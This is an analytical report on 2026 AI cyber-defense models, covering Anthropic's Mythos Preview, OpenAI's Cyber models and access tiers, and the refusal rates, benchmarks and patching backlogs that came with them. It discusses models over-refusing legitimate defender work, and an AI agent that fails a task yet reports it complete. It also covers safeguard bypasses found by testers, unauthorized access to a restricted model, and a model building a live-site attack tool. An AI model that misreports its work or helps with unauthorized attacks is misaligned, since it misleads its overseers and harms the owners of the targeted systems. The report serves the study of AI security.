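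The fourth position was that public authorities should have a say. In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, Schneier (2026) called for independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. The Trump administration intervened more directly by objecting to Anthropic's plans for new customers.

### Picking winners and losers

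OpenAI's Fouad Matin said that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, and he had a good point about defenders with unusual software. Schneier explains that language models work best on code that resembles their training data, such as browsers and the Linux operating system. Glasswing's partners make much of that code. Mythos Preview, when it worked alone, was probably weaker on factory controls, medical devices and the software of regional banks, which resemble the training data less. An attacker who understood a particular medical device could make up for that weakness by guiding the model, and so could a specialist who defends such devices, but only with access to the model. Schneier doubts that fifty companies can replace the expertise of the whole research community, and points out that the people who would suffer from a bad choice have no say in it.

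Anthropic's best reply is that some organizations have to get access first while safeguards are weak, and that a fix in widely used software protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic reported in May that its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high-severity or critical flaws, a figure that counts findings rather than fixes. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws in a single release while testing Mythos Preview, and Firefox's users benefited without having access to the model.

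As Willison had pointed out, OpenAI also chose who got GPT-5.4-Cyber, so its program differed more from Project Glasswing in the tier below, where users only had to pass an identity check.

At the end of April 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to more companies. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, the plan would have brought the total to about 120 organizations, and the administration was concerned about security and computing power. Anthropic responded that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional members with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

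The government went further on June 12, when a White House directive banned all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In response, Anthropic paused both models for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse course. They argued that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who organized the letter, told Axios that the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research" (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

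Voters can hold officials, but not companies, accountable for such decisions. But in April Schneier had asked for audits and published error rates, which would leave the choice of customers with the developer and give outsiders a way to judge that choice.

### Do refusals burden defenders more than attackers?

Campbell and colleagues, who measured refusals in a student defense competition, argue that refusals hinder defenders more than attackers. An attacker can use a model not trained to refuse, remove the refusals from an open-weight model through further training, or get around them with a jailbreak. But a hospital's security team usually has to use the products the hospital has approved.

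The problem is worse for automated defenders. A person can reword a request that the model refuses, but an AI agent may fail and still report the job as complete. At the refusal rates the study found, an agent that needed help with one malware task and one system-hardening task would get help with both only 37% of the time, assuming the refusals were independent. The study used models from 2024, so the figure for newer ones may be quite different.

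Campbell and colleagues tested only defenders' requests, so they did not measure how much refusals slow attackers. Refusals do slow attackers when the unrestricted alternatives are clearly worse. If GPT-5.4 refuses to write a phishing message, a criminal loses little, because many other models can write one. Refusing to write a browser exploit may delay the criminal by months, since even Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model, never completed one in the British and American government tests. The argument against refusals is therefore convincing for routine work but weaker for exploit development, which OpenAI and Anthropic most wanted to restrict.

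Members of Project Glasswing also had requests refused. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) describes how the internet company used Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Anthropic had supplied the model without the extra safeguards on its public models, but the model still declined some requests. It refused to look for flaws in one project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment. In another case, it confirmed several serious memory flaws but then refused to write a demonstration exploit.

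Cloudflare concluded that such refusals are too inconsistent to be a complete safety boundary. They waste honest teams' time, and a patient attacker can keep rephrasing a refused request. This is a reason to check users' identities, as OpenAI does, although identity checks also have flaws.

### Unauthorized access to Mythos Preview

On April 21, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online chat had been using Mythos Preview without permission since April 7, the day Anthropic announced it. The group got in partly because one member was a contractor for Anthropic, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) in Fortune. SiliconANGLE wrote that Bloomberg's source had backed up the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, and that the group had not used the model for cybersecurity.

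Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment. Its statement does not confirm the details, which come from Bloomberg's source.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was "bound to happen". He said that thousands of people at the member companies probably had access, and that each new member made a leak more likely. He also said China must already have breached the model, but gave no evidence beyond the incident.

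Neither article reports that anyone copied Mythos Preview's weights, although Fortune's headline says the group "leaked" the model. The group used it through a vendor's environment, so Anthropic could still cut them off, which it couldn't do with a stolen copy. The access limits failed to keep unauthorized people out, but there is no sign that Anthropic lost control of the model itself.

Lindner's reasoning is an even stronger argument against OpenAI's program, which is larger and also relies on monitoring. In the incident, the group reportedly still had access two weeks after getting in, which shows that a short list of members can't make up for failing to notice who is actually using the model.

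### Were the flaws new and serious?

When OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, Axios reported that some security experts thought many of the flaws AI tools found were neither new nor easy to exploit. OpenAI published no findings for GPT-5.4-Cyber, so most of the evidence on these objections comes from Mythos Preview.

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, wrote in May that AI tools find more examples of familiar mistakes and that none had yet reported a new kind of vulnerability to his project. The sceptics were right in that sense, but a familiar mistake in an unexpected place can still be a zero-day. The missing check in the file-sharing program is a very common error, and an attacker could use it as long as the developer didn't know about it.

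Pesoli and colleagues warn against being impressed by a flaw's age. A 27-year-old bug may be hard for an attacker to reach, and someone may have known about it privately for years.

The sceptics were also partly right about severity. By May 22, security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 flaws in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical. Reviewers had agreed with the model's severity ratings more often in the much smaller sample that Anthropic published in April.

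The maintainers of open-source projects were stricter still. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger almost five months after the launch. Of the findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers.

Garrity also questioned whether nine in ten findings were real, because the ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). Those 247 were only 9% of the 2,736 findings in the ledger, so the comparison doesn't disprove Anthropic's figure. But most findings were still open, so that share could grow.

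In April, Schneier asked how often the model raises false alarms before anyone filters its output. Neither set of figures is enough to fully answer that question. Another copy of the model checked the results as part of Anthropic's process, so the 90.6% doesn't describe the raw results.

### Could other models have done the same?

If cheaper public models can do what Mythos Preview does, there is little reason to restrict it. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort tested whether such models could find flaws that Anthropic had showcased. He gave them only the relevant code and some context. All eight models found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but only one fully worked out the subtler OpenBSD flaw. When Fort tried six of the models on the corrected FreeBSD code, only one consistently recognized that it was safe.

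Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a harder test, in which five models had to search a whole file. None reliably identified either flaw. GPT-5.4 flagged the vulnerable FreeBSD function in two of eight attempts when given the whole file, and in all eight when given only that function. Knowing where to look is a large part of finding a flaw. But Anthropic found the OpenBSD flaw in about a thousand runs, so eight attempts don't show what the other models could do with as many. Semgrep and Fort's company, AISLE, both sell security tools, so each has an interest in how people interpret these results.

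Cloudflare's experience helps explain the disagreement. Other leading models found a fair number of the same bugs in its code as Mythos Preview, but stopped before combining them into a working attack. Mythos Preview could combine them and prove that a flaw was exploitable. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, by a penetration tester, cites a similar gap on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview produced exploits that took full control for 16 to 18 of the 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 did so for one or two.

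Results for finding flaws vary much more. Mythos Preview found little in curl, but Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 Firefox flaws as high severity. This may be partly because curl is much smaller than a browser. Semgrep later tested models on one kind of flaw, in which users can open other people's records by changing an identifier. Its *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* ranks Mythos 15th of 17 by share of known flaws found, behind an open-weight model. Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method from the others, so the exact rank means little.

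The sceptics were therefore largely right that other models could find many of the same flaws, but wrong if they meant those models could exploit them equally well.

Some critics went further and called the launch marketing. OpenAI's Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", though he was promoting a competing product. Stenberg called the hype "primarily marketing" but wrote that AI tools were much better than traditional code analyzers. Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. According to the penetration tester's essay, Schneier advises AISLE. Anthropic gained publicity, but the exploit results show that the advance it described was real.

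### The patching bottleneck

A flaw does less harm once someone has fixed it, and Pesoli and colleagues argue that fixing, not finding, now limits how much defenders gain from AI. They divide the work into stages and calculate the cost of each accepted fix as

(*G* + *V* + *R* + *T*) / (*N* × *s*)

*G* is the cost of generating possible findings, *V* of checking them, *R* of preparing patches and tests, and *T* of having maintainers review and release the fixes. *N* is the number of possible findings, and *s* is the share that are real security flaws. AI reduces *G* sharply, but the other costs fall only if the reports are accurate and include usable evidence and patches.

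Mozilla received 112 reports about Firefox from Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and accepted 22 as vulnerabilities, or about one in five. Pesoli and colleagues assume that an expert takes half an hour to two hours to check a report and costs $100 to $250 an hour. On those assumptions, checking all 112 would cost $5,600 to $56,000, or about $255 to $2,545 per accepted flaw, even if the model were free.

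Mythos Preview's reports seem to need less sorting. With 90.6% of them accurate, a reviewer checks about 1.1 reports for each real flaw. Outside firms measured that rate, while Mozilla's own staff measured the earlier one, so the two may not be directly comparable. More accurate reports leave more real flaws waiting for someone to write and release a patch.

By May 22, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high-severity or critical flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes dashboard figures of 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched across all severities. Anthropic said the patch count was low because many reports were recent, some fixes had probably gone uncounted, and maintainers already had too much to do. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

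The problem persisted almost five months after the launch, when Garrity counted 202 fixed findings in the ledger and Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Even the higher count was about a quarter of the findings Anthropic had already reported by May.

#### An invented example

Suppose the file-sharing program has become popular, and its maintainers receive 300 valid reports a month but can fix only 60. The numbers in this example are invented.

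| | After 1 month | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid reports received | 300 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Flaws fixed | 60 | 360 | 720 |
| Backlog | 240 | 1,440 | 2,880 |

The backlog grows by 240 reports a month. If the reports stopped after a year, the team would need another four years to clear it. If a better model doubled the number of valid reports to 600 a month, the backlog would grow by 540 a month, but the team would still fix 60, so its users would get no more patches than before. They might get fewer, because the people who fix the bugs would also have to read the extra reports.

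A program becomes more dangerous when attackers can use similar models to find the same flaws that have been reported in it. A longer backlog of reports doesn't in itself add to the danger, because the flaws were there before anyone reported them.

Finding more flaws could still help if it showed the team which ones to fix first. If 30 of the 300 monthly reports were severe and the ratings were accurate, the team could fix all 30 and have time for 30 others. But if the model rated 150 reports as severe, including those 30, and the team picked 60 of the 150 at random, it would fix only about 12 of the truly severe flaws. Inflated severity ratings like those Garrity found could therefore make a backlog much more harmful.

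#### Raising the number of fixes

Pesoli and colleagues want the organization that finds a flaw to pay for checking it and to send the maintainers a tested patch. They would judge such programs by the number of accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time. Who gets access also matters, because a company can usually fix its own code faster than volunteers can fix a shared project. Business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks through Anthropic's Claude Security product.

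AI-written patches do not remove the need for people. Cloudflare let Mythos Preview write some, and a few fixed the original bug but broke something else. Some security teams told Cloudflare they now aim to install patches within two hours of a flaw's publication, but a team whose tests take a day can only do that by skipping them. Cloudflare recommends making flaws harder to exploit in the meantime, for example by blocking attacks before they reach the program and keeping a break-in to one part from spreading to others.

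### Where the positions agree

Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face all expected other developers to build systems with similar hacking skills, and Schneier already doubted in April that Mythos Preview was unique. All of them also wanted defenders to use AI before attackers gained the same abilities. They disagreed mainly about whether delaying access to the strongest models hinders attackers more than defenders.

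Investigators could help settle the dispute by tracing serious AI-assisted attacks to the models used and asking whether the victims could have fixed the flaws earlier with better access. If most attackers used open-weight models, and the victims had the staff to fix the flaws but had been refused a capable model, the case for fewer restrictions would be stronger. If many attackers used verified accounts, that would support Anthropic's caution. OpenAI's approach would gain support if few verified users misused their access and they fixed many flaws that Glasswing's members would not have reached. If the victims already knew about the flaws but had no one to fix them, wider access would have made little difference.

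## April to June 2026: GPT-5.5 brings stronger cyber capability to all users

When OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, it predicted that versions of its existing safeguards would be enough for more powerful general models. It tested that prediction nine days later, on April 23, by releasing GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model. In British government tests, GPT-5.5 did about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was still withholding from the public.

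### Who could use GPT-5.5

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), the model went first to people with paid ChatGPT and Codex plans. OpenAI delayed API access by a day because other companies' software needed different safeguards. On May 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant, which the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes as the first Instant model to be treated as High for cyber capability.

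Subscribers could use GPT-5.5 without joining TAC or showing any connection to security work. API customers paid $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, about a fifth to a quarter of what Anthropic charged Glasswing members for Mythos Preview.

### The British government's results

The UK institute AISI published its evaluation on April 30. It used 95 capture-the-flag tasks in four levels of difficulty, along with "The Last Ones", its simulated attack on a company network. The harder tasks covered reverse engineering, exploits for memory flaws, attacks on encryption and the unpacking of disguised malware. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports these results for the expert level:

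| Model | Access in April | Average success on expert tasks | Network attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Public | 71.4% | Completed in 2 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Restricted | 68.6% | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.4 | Public | 52.4% | Not completed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Public | 48.6% | Not completed |

GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview on the expert tasks means very little, since AISI put it within the margin of error. All four percentages are consistent with 21 tasks attempted five times each. If that was the setup, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 75 of 105 attempts, three more than Mythos Preview.

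OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gives margins of error for an earlier round of AISI's testing, done before the model's release. GPT-5.5 scored 66.7%, plus or minus 15.9 points, and GPT-5.4 scored 52.4%, plus or minus 19.2. These ranges overlap, so even the size of the improvement over GPT-5.4 is uncertain. In the April 30 figures, the gap between the two OpenAI models is 20 successful attempts. GPT-5.5 could have gained that many by solving, on every attempt, just four tasks that GPT-5.4 always failed.

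The network attack results don't show a clear difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview either. The models differed by one success in ten attempts, which could easily be luck, and both averaged about 22 of the 32 steps. GPT-5.5 failed "Cooling Tower", AISI's industrial simulation, at the same early stage as Mythos Preview.

In May, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, while a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time. But the newer Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower" three times, so Anthropic's model had probably moved ahead in long attacks.

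AISI was also running out of tests hard enough to tell such models apart. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, and estimates the longest tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability. In February, it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with every eight months in its estimate from the previous November. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both exceeded the faster trend. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 succeeded in every attempt at five of them, even with a low limit on tokens. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth every time too.

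### Whether the results undercut Anthropic's caution

Willison (2026) wrote on April 30 that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos but "generally available right now". Schneier (2026) made the same observation two weeks later in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic might not have needed to restrict Mythos, or might have restricted it because the company was short of computing power.

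That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. AISI tested models on prepared puzzles and simulated networks, not on finding unknown flaws in real software. Anthropic's main worry was exploit development, and Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench.

OpenAI found a similar weakness in its own VulnLMP test. It gave GPT-5.5 the source code of widely used, well-protected programs, including browsers, and let the model pursue many lines of investigation at once for days. A crash counted only as a lead. Full credit required proof that an attacker could use the flaw, which separate software then checked. GPT-5.5 found credible memory flaws and in some cases gained partial control over a program, but it never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI wrote that the model had trouble judging which leads deserved more work. This was part of its case for rating GPT-5.5 High and not Critical.

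Other testers found varying degrees of improvement. The US testing center CAISI found only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex when its experts worked with the model by hand. Irregular, which tested the model for OpenAI, found that the average success rate on its long attack scenarios rose from 9% to 26% and the cost per success fell by more than half. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* says the improvement matters most for novices and moderately skilled attackers. Irregular still found limits in operational security, which includes an attacker's ability to stay hidden.

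### A restricted model built on an older base

OpenAI gave AISI GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, but AISI published no score for it, so GPT-5.4's score is the best available estimate of its skill. If fine-tuning mainly made the model more willing to help, as tests of its successors suggest, GPT-5.4-Cyber would have scored near 52.4% on the expert tasks. GPT-5.5 would then have overtaken it in skill within nine days, while OpenAI was still reviewing applications for GPT-5.4-Cyber.

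However, AISI tested the capabilities of a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI had supplied with reduced refusals, so the public did not get everything that AISI measured. A vetted tester who needed an exploit might still have got more help from GPT-5.4-Cyber than from GPT-5.5, which was more capable but more restricted.

To illustrate how a model's compliance and skill combine, suppose someone asks each model for 100 exploits they have no right to use. The numbers in this example are invented.

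| | Requests the model attempts | Success rate when it tries | Working exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | 90 | 50% | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 with working safeguards | 5 | 70% | 3 or 4 |
| GPT-5.5 after someone defeats the safeguards | 90 | 70% | 63 |

The main danger of a permissive model is that the wrong person gets access, which OpenAI can limit by controlling who uses it. OpenAI can't restrict a capable general model to a short list of approved users, so it has to rely on safeguards, and anyone who learns of a failure in them could exploit it. Greater skill also makes some attacks possible for the first time, which greater willingness alone can't do.

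### How the April prediction held up

OpenAI added to the safeguards it had in April by restricting large-scale automated searches for flaws and the chaining of exploits. Its monitors blocked this work for users outside TAC. OpenAI warned that some people might find the stricter classifiers "annoying initially".

OpenAI could now move a suspicious account to a stricter blocking setting or prompt its owner to apply for TAC. It was also making arrangements with API customers that handled a lot of security work. Some would preserve content the classifiers had flagged as a severe risk so OpenAI could investigate, and others would share information about threats.

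AISI found a way past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards and could not verify the final fix. OpenAI reported that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity bypass that a separate group of outside testers had found. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.

The prediction was right about the kind of safeguards OpenAI would use, but the company had to strengthen them immediately. It is less clear whether they were sufficient, because OpenAI's own test of the final version was favorable, but the independent testers who had broken an earlier version never got to test the final one.

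The new restrictions also shifted more defenders toward TAC. OpenAI had asked its Cyber Frontier Risk Council, a group of outside advisers, where the safeguards might interfere with legitimate work. The advisers wanted much vulnerability research to remain available to everyone, as long as users worked on their own software, open-source code or a test system, and the model produced defensive results such as patches. They thought some advanced work was too sensitive for general release but still important for verified defenders. The developer of the file-sharing program could therefore expect help fixing the missing check, but might need TAC access to run a large automated search for other flaws.

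### The GPT-5.5-Cyber preview

On May 7, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for organizations that defend critical infrastructure. OpenAI now described three levels of access, all based on GPT-5.5: the default model, the same model with TAC, and the Cyber model. It reserved the Cyber model for approved work, such as penetration testing, that still ran into refusals.

OpenAI illustrated the levels with two requests about the published React flaw. It did not show either request at all three levels, so two cells in the table below are blank.

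| Request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with TAC | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an exploit to demonstrate the flaw | A warning, or safer help such as rules for searching logs | The exploit, a vulnerable server to try it on, and instructions | |
| Use the exploit to run a harmless command on a live website | | Advice on checking and upgrading one's own systems | A tool that attacks the website and records the result |

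Suppose a hospital hires a penetration tester to check a website that may contain this flaw. With the default model, the tester could find out whether the site runs an affected version. With TAC, the tester could also get an exploit to try on a copy of the site. Another defense might block that exploit on the real site, so to learn whether the real site is open to attack, the tester would need the Cyber model or would have to test it by hand.

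GPT-5.5-Cyber built the tool to attack a live site even though the request did not claim permission and gave only a placeholder address. OpenAI said it paired the model with stronger verification, monitoring for misuse and limits on approved uses.

Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor quoted in the University of Illinois' *OpenAI's Daybreak Bets on Agentic Cyber Defense* (2026), thought the model appeared more useful for long jobs, in which it finds a bug, proposes a patch, runs tests and tries again. He considered this more important than benchmark gains. But he spoke in May, when OpenAI still described the preview as mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, so some of the benefit may have come from fewer interruptions.

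### The June update

The full version followed on June 22, and OpenAI called it both more permissive and more capable. It published these comparisons:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce known flaws | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in complex software and demonstrate them | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into exploits that run unauthorized code | 25.95% | 39.5% |

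Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that Claude Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model, scored 83.8% on CyberGym. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored slightly higher, on a benchmark where leading models were already close together. GPT-5.4 had scored 79.0%.

The gain on ExploitGym is far larger, at about 50% over GPT-5.5's score. It is also the hardest to interpret, because GPT-5.5 is most likely to refuse tasks that involve writing exploits. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model declined. If GPT-5.5 declined tasks it could have solved, part of the gain comes from fewer refusals rather than greater skill.

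Approved users now had a model that was more useful for attacks than the public one. In April, OpenAI had released a permissive model, but a more skilled public model soon followed. In June, the restricted model was both more permissive and more skilled than the public one, so OpenAI had more reason to guard it closely. The company still recommended GPT-5.5 with TAC to most defenders. It credited GPT-5.5 and Codex Security with helping to find flaws in Firefox, Safari and several operating systems.

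### Daybreak and its partners

OpenAI had introduced Daybreak, its broader cyber defense program, on May 11. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches Daybreak to take on Anthropic’s Mythos in cyber defence* (2026) describes it as combining the three GPT-5.5 options, Codex Security and a group of security companies. TAC became part of Daybreak and still provided access to the less restricted options. DIGIT's *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak* explains that TAC mainly helped vetted users find and fix flaws, whereas Daybreak was meant to deal with them while programmers were still writing the software. Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* reports that OpenAI wanted Daybreak to rank the most serious problems, write and test patches, and return evidence that customers could show to auditors.

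By June 22, Codex Security had scanned more than 30,000 codebases. Reviewers had marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and software had classified at least 500,000 others as fixed. People had therefore confirmed only about one in eight of these fixes. OpenAI didn't break the totals down by severity, so they can't be compared with the 3,000 critical and high-severity fixes it reported in April.

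OpenAI also tried to reduce the work for maintainers who receive such findings. More than 30 open-source projects, including curl and Python, agreed to join Patch the Planet, OpenAI's project with Trail of Bits. Paid researchers check each flaw and its patch, and remove duplicates, before anything reaches a maintainer. In terms of Pesoli and colleagues' cost formula, OpenAI was paying for much of the checking and patch preparation, but maintainers still had to review and release the fixes.

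The Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, announced the same day, let participating security vendors build GPT-5.5 with TAC into products and services for their customers. It did not include GPT-5.5-Cyber. Until then, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*, approved organizations had used the cyber models mainly on systems they owned or had permission to test. OpenAI displayed the logos of 28 companies, including Cisco, CrowdStrike, IBM and Accenture.

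A hospital that already bought protection from one of these vendors could now benefit without applying to OpenAI or learning to operate the model. Only the vendor had direct access, which made it harder for a customer to misuse the model. The drawback is that OpenAI may not know whose system the model is working on or why, a concern it had raised in April about other companies' platforms. OpenAI said it would work with partners on monitoring and preventing abuse.

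OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes the program's later form, in which vendors can build the models into their products or have their trained staff use them on a customer's behalf.

### What became of GPT-5.4-Cyber

On April 23, OpenAI was still inviting organizations that defend critical infrastructure to apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber. Two weeks later, it described the access levels without mentioning that model and listed GPT-5.5-Cyber at the top instead. GPT-5.4-Cyber had been OpenAI's leading security model for about three weeks.

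The date it stopped working is less certain. LLM Reference gives October 1 but cites no source. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of models the company is withdrawing from its API, had no entry for GPT-5.4-Cyber in August. The November version has none either, but it covers only future shutdowns, so it would omit a model withdrawn in October. OpenAI may also never have listed the model, because it was not on general sale through the API.

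On November 5, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, the successor to GPT-5.4-Cyber, on February 1, 2027, and advised customers to move to the most capable cyber model available to them. GPT-5.4-Cyber was no longer in the program by December, but OpenAI does not appear to have announced its retirement publicly.

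## June to December 2026: successor models, stricter tiers and rising attacks

After moving on from GPT-5.4-Cyber, OpenAI kept its April design of checking users' identities and reserving a separate, more permissive model for those it trusted most. By November it had renamed the tiers, released three more Cyber models and added conditions for using them. For a few weeks in the summer, the US government also influenced who could use one of OpenAI's general-purpose models.

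### A government limit on GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, at the US government's request, OpenAI initially limited its new general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small vetted group. Until then, OpenAI had reserved its strictest vetting for the permissive Cyber models. The new limit also excluded people with no interest in security.

OpenAI complied but wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from companies, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It called the limit a short-term step toward a wider release within weeks, and said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

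Critics had made a similar complaint about selective access to Cyber models, but the June limit was stricter. A hospital outside the preview could not use GPT-5.6 Sol at all, whereas one that failed to get GPT-5.4-Cyber in April could still use GPT-5.4.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated July 9, describes safeguards for delivering the GPT-5.6 models "safely and at scale, around the world". OpenAI treated all three models as High for cyber capability, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest to run. In February, only one coding model had that rating. By July, a High rating no longer distinguished the models OpenAI restricted from those it sold to everyone.

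### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

On August 10, OpenAI split access to its cyber capabilities into two tiers and released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) noted that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading companies' models.

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Models in August | General models, including GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber |
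| What changes for the user | OpenAI removes the outside safeguards that block cyber requests | The model itself also refuses less |
| Intended work | Finding flaws, reviewing code, analyzing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches | Advanced vulnerability research, exploit development, red teaming |
| Closest equivalent in April | GPT-5.4 with TAC | GPT-5.4-Cyber |

Even with the safeguards removed, OpenAI still required identity checks and legal attestations in both tiers, and it restricted and monitored how customers used the models. It also urged customers of its coding tool, Codex, to turn on a review mode that separately checks any action needing elevated permissions before it runs and can block one that looks destructive.

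The next day, OpenAI made both tiers available through Amazon Bedrock, which lets companies run AI models in their existing Amazon cloud systems. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) presents this as a convenience for defenders. For example, a hospital that already keeps its records with Amazon could use the models there. But in April, OpenAI had been wary of offering permissive models through other companies' platforms.

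### How much a permissive model adds to verified access

OpenAI's August test of advanced security requests, such as building an exploit chain, lets readers separate the effect of verified access from that of a different model.

| Model and access | Share of requests completed | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual safeguards | 1.5% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% | 20 |
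| GPT-5.5-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 57.3% | 573 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% | 950 |

For every 1,000 of these requests, approval for Blue gave users 5 more answers, and moving from Blue to GPT-5.6-Cyber gave them another 930. Almost all of the unanswered requests were blocked because OpenAI had trained Sol to refuse them, and an identity check does not change that training.

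In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a Mac program that bypasses the prompts protecting stored passwords and decrypts Chrome's cookies. Cookies can keep a person logged in to a website, so someone who steals them may not need the password. A red team might want the program to show a client what an intruder could steal from an employee's laptop. Sol refused under both kinds of access, as did GPT-5.5-Cyber, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied.

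OpenAI chose requests that its general models were likely to refuse, so these results don't show that Blue was useless. In the May example with the React flaw, TAC alone was enough to get an exploit from GPT-5.5. Blue therefore helps most with requests that the monitor would block, while Red helps most with those that the model itself would refuse.

The 57.3% figure means that GPT-5.5-Cyber turned down more than two in five of these requests, even though it was a specialized model for vetted customers. Security researchers also complained of persistent refusals. GPT-5.4-Cyber may have refused often too, but the August results don't include it.

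### Completing a request is not the same as succeeding

OpenAI's August "completion rate" measures only how often models "will respond". By that description, an exploit that doesn't work could still count as a completed request.

GPT-5.6-Cyber scored only 32.1% on ExploitGym, where the model has to turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Its 95.0% score came from a test with different tasks, so multiplying the two scores would not give an overall success rate. But the gap between them shows that a model can fail at many of the tasks it is willing to try.

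OpenAI's other comparisons between Sol and the Cyber model were mixed:

| Test | What the model has to do | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into exploits in a controlled environment | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Internal zero-day test | Find new flaws in open-source code and judge their severity | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Internal discovery and reporting test | Find serious flaws, prove them and write a good report | GPT-5.6 Sol |
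| ExploitBench | Develop a flaw in Chrome's V8 component into a full exploit | GPT-5.6 Sol |

OpenAI thought the Cyber model lost points on reporting because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. ExploitBench is harder than ExploitGym because it leaves more of Chrome's protections on and gives the model less information. Sol did best on ExploitBench within the usual limit of 300 turns, but its lead narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600.

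Sol did best at writing exploits on ExploitBench, yet it completed only 2.0% of the advanced requests under the same Blue access. Its refusals seem to depend on the form and setting of a task as well as on whether the task involves exploits. Linder and colleagues had found something similar when they changed only the introduction to a request. An approved user might therefore get more help from Sol by giving it a clearly bounded task in a test environment, but a dishonest user could try the same thing.

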